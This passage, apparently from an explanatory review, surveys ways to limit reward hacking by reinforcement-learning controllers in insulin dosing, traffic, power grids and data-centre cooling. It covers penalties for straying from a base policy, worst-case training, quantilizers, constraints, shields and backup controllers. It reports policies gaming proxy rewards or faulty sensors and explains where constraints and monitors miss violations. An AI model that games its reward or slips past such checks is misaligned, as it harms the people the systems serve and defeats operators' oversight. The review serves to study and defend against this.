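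Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give to answers, not the situations those answers lead to. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but in a task with many steps, small differences between the models' actions can add up and lead to different situations.

Suppose the base policy gives a diabetes patient either a slightly low or a slightly high dose of insulin every five minutes, with equal probability. A low dose raises blood sugar by 5 mg/dL and a high dose lowers it by 5, so the average stays at 120. A new policy chooses the low dose 60 per cent of the time because insulin costs money. Any single decision looks ordinary, but average blood sugar rises by 1 mg/dL per step. After 12 hours it reaches 264, far above the usual upper limit of 180.

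In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator, a policy with doses similar to the base policy's took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. A penalty on the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, covers the patient's blood sugar as well as the dose.

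Occupancy measures are harder to compute than action probabilities, so the researchers estimated them with a second network, trained to distinguish which of the two policies a given state and action came from. The more strongly this network associates a state and action with the new policy, the larger the penalty subtracted from the reward during training.

### Scores with and without a penalty

The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. For each kind of penalty, it shows the version with the best score.

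| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse seen in the first row, but penalising actions did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the epidemic and insulin tasks. With the policy trained on the true reward as the upper limit, penalising occupancy achieved 84 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic task, 86 per cent in the insulin task and only 21 per cent in the epidemic task. The χ² penalty worked best in the traffic and insulin tasks, and a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence worked best in the epidemic task.

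These scores are optimistic, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest true reward, which an operator could not do. The epidemic result is also fragile. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeated the experiment, and Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored −12.84, slightly worse than the base policy's −12.01.

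### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* therefore trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The calculation gives a second lower limit, again in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

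For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two formulas guarantee the following true gains.

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst-case formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The worst-case formula guarantees a much larger improvement for policies that stay close to the base policy. But both guarantees fall to zero at the same divergence, about 2.8 in this example, so the worst-case formula does not show that any additional policy is better than the base policy.

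In traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues' policy scored about −19,600 under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, while the worst-case policy scored −268. No designer would want a reward that extreme, so the researchers also tried a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. An engineer can see from the weights of the worst such reward where a policy is most vulnerable. This version depends on the list of quantities being complete. In the epidemic task, its worst-case score was 0.65 with the proxy's own quantities, but −0.17 once the list included the political cost that the proxy omits.

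Under the actual true reward, the extra caution had mixed effects.

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −12.84 |
| Worst case, any reward | −750 | −11.01 |
| Worst case, weighted sum | −675 | −9.90 |

Both worst-case methods earned somewhat less reward than the earlier method in traffic, where it already worked, and did better in the epidemic task, where it had failed. Part of the difference came from more thorough training of the network that estimates occupancy. With the same extra training, Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored −11.06 in the epidemic task, almost as well as the first worst-case method.

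The designer still has to choose a correlation. In the traffic task, the researchers evaluated two policies against the worst rewards with a correlation of 0.3. The policy trained for that correlation scored −268, while the one trained for 0.9 scored about −95,000. They suggest starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A policy can also rely less on a reward where the estimates of it disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* scores each action by

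J = m / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here m is the average value that several separately trained estimators give the action, σ_m is the spread of their estimates, and σ_h is the spread of rewards that several human judges assign. With the paper's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with m = 4, σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 2 scores 4/4 = 1. An action with m = 3 and both spreads equal to 0.1 scores 3/1.2 = 2.5, so the policy selects it over the first action despite its lower estimated value.

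The formula has the opposite effect on negative values. An action worth −8 with the larger spreads scores −2, while an action worth −3 with the smaller spreads scores −2.5, so the policy chooses the worse and less certain action. This would be a serious flaw for a grid reward that consists mostly of penalties.

In a small grid world with three deceptive "trap" squares, discounting cut visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent compared with a standard learning method. This is weak evidence that the method could find an unknown flaw. According to the paper's appendix, the human judges were simulated copies of the true reward with added noise, and one was five times as noisy on the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement between the judges marked the traps for the policy. The method did not depend entirely on this help, because in a smaller test with one trap, disagreement among the estimators alone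 still reduced visits from 16.2 to 4 per episode. But the full method's true return in that test was −4.0, the score of a policy that wanders for all 40 steps without reaching the goal.

Discounting the reward when estimates differ helps only if they differ where the reward is wrong. If a policy pushes current onto an unmetered line, all the estimators may rate the metered lines as healthy, and the policy then receives the full reward for the exploit.

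### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016 as a milder alternative to choosing the highest-scoring plan. A quantilizer draws plans from the base policy, ranks them by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 10 per cent, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. If the base policy is operators' ordinary planning, and it causes serious harm once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer causes serious harm at most once in 1,000, whatever is wrong with the proxy.

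For a single decision, picking from the top half gives a χ² divergence of 1, and picking from the top fifth gives 4. The guarantee weakens quickly if the quantilizer makes a new choice at every step. With q = 50 per cent, a series of ten choices can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base policy. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this, but the policy then cannot respond to events along the way.

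### The costs of staying close

A policy can meet both lower limits and still be poor if the base policy is poor. Weakening the penalty allows more improvement but also makes hacking easier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that reward repair depends less on a good base policy, because it uses the base policy only for comparison. Reward repair still matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was an untrained network. For a hospital or grid company with inconsistent past practice, reward repair may be more promising if experts can judge the results.

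Even with a good base policy, the penalty may barely increase when a new policy responds wrongly in rare emergencies. Suppose emergencies take up 0.1 per cent of operating time, and operators respond wrongly in one in ten. A new policy that responds wrongly every time adds only 0.009 to χ². If its other behaviour already gives a divergence of 1, the penalty at a correlation of 0.8 rises by 0.0027 standard deviations of the proxy reward. A proxy gain of about 2.7 standard deviations per step during emergencies would outweigh this increase, and rewards during emergencies are often extreme. A low average divergence is therefore no evidence that a policy handles emergencies safely.

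An emergency that never occurred under the base policy is worse, because neither formula then limits the possible loss. Software may also fail to detect such a case. In the worst-case study, the network meant to flag unfamiliar states and actions found none in the epidemic and insulin tasks, and the researchers suspected that it might have missed them.

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour also discourages good ideas. If operators have always cut off some customers to save an overloaded line, a switching plan that saves the line without cutting anyone off may be penalised as a large departure from past practice. The same penalty would have discouraged AlphaGo's Move 37. A company could allow gradual improvement by having experts review each new policy and making the approved one the next base policy. But each review could miss a small loss of true reward, and over several updates these losses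 could add up to a policy much worse than the original practice.

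## Constraints, run-time checks and fallback control

Engineers who cannot write a reliable reward for everything they care about can still forbid some outcomes. They can apply these limits during training, check each action before it takes effect, or install a separate controller that takes over when something goes wrong.

### Limits on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost C to the usual states, actions and rewards. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected total cost within a limit d:

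maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

According to Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, the most common way to solve this problem is *Lagrangian relaxation*. It turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Training raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d. The designer can therefore state the limit in measurable units, such as overloads per week, without guessing how many reward points an overload is worth.

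The limit applies only to the average number of overloads. Suppose a bold grid policy earns 100 points a week and causes four overloads, a cautious one earns 90 and causes none, and the limit is one overload a week. The bold policy scores higher when λ, the penalty per overload, is below 2.5, and the cautious one scores higher when it is above 2.5, so training can swing back and forth between them. Su and colleagues warn of such oscillation near the limit. The highest-scoring way to meet the limit is to use the bold policy one week in four, which averages 92.5 points and one overload a week, but all four overloads still happen in the same week.

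An average can also hide how severe a violation is. Su and colleagues describe one cost that measures how far a voltage strays outside a band of 5 per cent either side of its normal value. If the average excess is limited to 0.1 percentage points, a policy can meet the limit by holding the voltage 5.1 per cent too high for 100 steps. It can also meet the limit by keeping the voltage normal for 99 steps and letting it rise 15 per cent too high in one, which could damage equipment.

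Su and colleagues therefore separate these *cumulative* limits from *instantaneous* ones, which must hold at every step. They class most power-system limits as instantaneous, including equipment ratings and battery capacity. A cumulative limit suits harm that builds up, such as wear on circuit breakers, where the yearly total matters more than any single operation.

### Building a shield

A *shield* enforces a rule at every step by blocking or replacing actions that could lead to a violation. Engineers usually build one before training:

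1. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "no train is ever deadlocked".
2. Software translates the rule into a monitor, which follows events and enters a "bad" state once the rule is broken beyond repair.
3. The software combines the monitor with a model of the environment that lists every possible next state for each state and action.
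4. It deletes the bad states, then any state in which every available action could lead to a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes.
5. During training and operation, the shield permits only actions whose possible next states all survived the deletions.

A simple one-step lookahead lacks the fourth step. If two trains in Flatland enter a long single track from opposite ends, they may run for minutes before they meet, but the deadlock is certain as soon as both have entered, because trains in Flatland cannot reverse. A shield would hold one of the trains at the entrance.

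Su and colleagues contrast shields with *safety layers*, which take the action proposed by the policy and replace it with the nearest safe one. Suppose a power line is at 90 per cent of its limit, each extra megawatt from a power station adds 0.5 percentage points, and the policy proposes adding 40 MW. The safety layer cuts this to 20 MW. Many safety layers rely on a linear approximation like this, and if each megawatt actually adds 0.6 points, the line reaches 102 per cent of its limit. Shields also depend on a model, and Su and colleagues consider them hard to scale to complex or uncertain systems.

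### Shields for several trains

Giving each agent its own shield can be too strict when several agents act at once. Suppose two trains wait at opposite ends of a single track, and each can go or stay. The only unsafe combination is that both go. A shield that controls one train without access to the other train's planned action has to forbid going, so neither train ever moves.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with *contracts*, each made up of one promise per agent. If one train promises to give way, the other train's shield can let that train proceed. Each promise may rely on the others, so the software must certify the whole contract at once. It checks that the promises together imply the overall safety rule, that every agent always has at least one permitted action, and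 that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises. The agents then don't need to communicate during the run, provided that each can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes.

The software certifies a library of contracts before training starts. During training, a selection program tries these contracts and favours those that have recently earned the team the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so a certified shield applies at every step.

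The Flatland test placed two trains on a single track in a seven-by-three grid and required that neither ever be deadlocked. The search covered 4,097 contracts and certified 337. In this test, policies with contracts earned more reward than those with ordinary separate shields and nearly as much as a single central controller with a shield. Training took about an hour with either kind of shield, excluding the time to build the library. In three of the other five test environments, no ordinary separate shield could enforce the chosen rule.

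The safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, but it holds only for the modelled world, which had no breakdowns and limited episodes to 12 steps. Larger networks are much harder to handle because each added train multiplies the number of joint states. If each train can be in 50 situations, two trains have 2,500 joint states and ten have about 10¹⁷. The rule also allows trains to never depart, so the reward still has to encourage movement.

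### Checks on a single recommendation

Simpler checks examine each action just before it takes effect. *Action masking* removes options that the equipment or the operating rules do not allow. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that used masking while running the cooling plants of a university campus and a large commercial building. Every five minutes, the policy chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Rules on permitted settings cut the possible combinations from roughly 10 million to about 100,000.

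Masking cannot rule out a legal action with bad consequences, so the policy also predicted the effect of each remaining action. It discarded an action if the average of ten neural networks' predictions plus their spread exceeded the limit. With a limit of 45°F for the supply water, an average prediction of 44.2°F passes if the spread is 0.5°F but fails if it is 1.0°F.

Grid engineers have better models of their equipment and can run a power-flow simulation of each proposed switching action. The simulation calculates the flow on every line in the model, so it could even expose a policy that pushes current onto an unmetered line. However, testing five plans against the loss of each of 200 lines takes 1,000 simulations, or 100 seconds at a tenth of a second each. The check also covers only the conditions it simulates, so a plan can pass now and cause an overload when demand rises in the evening.

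A different check compares the policy's advice with an independent calculation. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, designed such a system for a simulated formaldehyde plant. An *influence diagram*, a probabilistic model that experts build from the plant's physics, identifies a fault, the procedure for handling it, and a range for any setting the operator must adjust. A reinforcement-learning policy then calculates an exact value. The operator sees this value only if it lies within the range, and otherwise sees just the procedure and the range.

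For example, if the range for a nitrogen valve is 40 to 50 per cent, the operator might see a recommendation of 46 but never one of 70. The check is useful because the diagram does not use the policy's reward. It still allows wrong values within the range, and it may hide a good value if the experts' model is mistaken. The experiment, with 47 participants, compared people who had the AI support with people who did not, so it does not show how much the range check contributed.

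### Handing over to a backup controller

*Run-time assurance* adds a monitor and a simple, well-tested backup controller to a system that runs a learned policy. The monitor hands control to the backup when conditions become unsafe. Engineers have to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the backup works, but they don't have to prove anything about the learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against a human fighter pilot's mistakes in much the same way.

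The monitor must hand control to the backup while the backup can still prevent the damage. Suppose the air in a server room must stay below 27°C, can warm by up to 0.4°C a minute, and keeps warming for three minutes after the backup starts. A monitor that measures continuously must switch at 25.8°C, but one that measures every five minutes must switch at 23.8°C, because the air could warm for eight minutes before the backup stops the rise. Slow measurement therefore reduces performance even if nothing goes wrong, because the backup has to take over earlier.

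The backup also needs to be safe in the situation where it takes over. A cooling plant usually has a rule-based controller that has been in service for years. A power grid in an emergency may have no safe default, since doing nothing can lead to a blackout. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) cite ISO 21448, a car-safety standard that calls for designers to define the conditions a system is built for, detect when it has left them, and then trigger a safe fallback. They surveyed AI agents for power systems, vehicles, communication networks and supercomputing, and found that designers in all four fields rarely combined formal proofs with run-time monitoring.

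### Cooling in data centres

The best-known deployed example is the cooling software in Google's data centres. It began in 2016 as an advisory system (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Operators learned from its recommendations but found them too much work to carry out, much as Swissgrid's operators later did. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision.

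Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators set. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. If the software breaks a limit anyway, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the software off at any time and return to the older rules.

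Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, which gave up some savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical level rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao describe the operation as safe but do not report how often the backup took over, which would be the most useful figure for judging the safeguards.

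This system may not count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of the confirmed cases because it lacks a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describe its algorithm as similar to their own. Their trials in the two buildings are better documented, and cut energy use by 9 and 13 per cent compared with Trane's rule-based controller.

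In those trials, the rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the policy took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. A person then had to flip the switch again to re-engage the policy. This forces someone to notice the failure, whereas a policy that regained control automatically could fail repeatedly without anyone investigating.

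The policy kept within the limits on temperatures, flows and other readings most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) describes another policy, which learned from old records and then controlled cooling in a working data centre for 2,000 hours of experiments. It saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. But 2,000 hours is less than three months, too short to show how a policy handles a fault that occurs once in several years. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment still lags behind the algorithms.

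### Whether constraints only move the problem

People have to write the constraints, just as they have to write the reward, and may forget the same things. Luo and colleagues had to translate the building managers' knowledge into 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. The managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but found it very hard to list all such situations in advance. Some of the limits contradicted each other and left the policy with no permitted action. Others forbade things the rule-based controller did routinely, and the team had to relax them.

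An optimised policy also tends to settle at a limit if that increases its reward. Human operators often keep an unwritten margin, but nothing makes the policy do the same. For example, Luo and colleagues restricted chillers to one start or stop every two hours. A policy could comply and still switch a chiller 12 times a day, far more often than any engineer intended. In the trials, hand-written rules determined how many chillers ran.

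One result from the trials shows how hard this behaviour can be to judge. The policy kept the supply water as warm as it could within the 45°F limit, which was checked using the main supply sensor. The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so the policy learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which made the main sensor read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement because the old controller had cooled the water more than necessary, but they do not report which sensors were right. Their assessment is correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if it read 2°F too low, the water was too warm and the policy had exploited a faulty measurement without breaking any written limit.

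Some limits are much easier to state than a full objective. Engineers already know the thermal rating of a line, and air traffic regulators have fixed the minimum distance between aircraft. Engineers can write "no line above its rating" without deciding how many minutes of freight delay are worth one overload. With such limits in place, a flawed reward can do harm only within them. If the limits rule out blackouts and collisions, the remaining failures are more likely to be ones that people can notice and correct.

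Even well-known limits need interpretation. Some power lines can carry a brief overload, and Project Bluebird's agents failed their examination even though they had kept the aircraft apart. Other harms, such as lost goodwill with a neighbouring grid company, have no set limit, so designers still need a better reward, an impact measure or human judgement to address them. Constraints are therefore most valuable against severe harms that engineers already understand, and offer little protection against side effects that nobody has thought of.

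### Reward reports, staged trials and official guidance

The reward and the constraints can both turn out to be wrong, so operators need a way to revisit them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why the designers chose its states, actions and rewards, and which alternatives they rejected. The designers write the first version before deployment. A change log then tracks what the policy has learned to do, so that the designers can revisit the objective if the policy has found a way to hack it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes six sections for such a document, including one on performance measures and likely failures and one on the outside organisations the designers answer to.

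A grid company's reward report might record that the reward omits breaker wear, and require a review if switching rises 20 per cent above last year's level, so that the company monitors the known omission. Gilbert and colleagues argue for reward reports but do not test whether the reports catch failures earlier. A company could also fill one in as a formality.

Staged trials limit the damage while a policy is still unproven. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its policy in a simulator because learning on live equipment could interrupt services or let temperatures become unsafe. Google's system first gave advice, then took direct control within a narrow range that Google planned to widen. In the building trials, the policy and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months, which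 also allowed a fair comparison under similar weather. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) argues that limits must hold at every moment of every episode, with a reliable rule-based controller as the starting point.

Government agencies have begun to recommend similar precautions. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as power stations and water works. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether each use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. For a grid company, a fail-safe would mean keeping the conventional controls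 working, and the staff in practice with them, after the learned policy has taken over.
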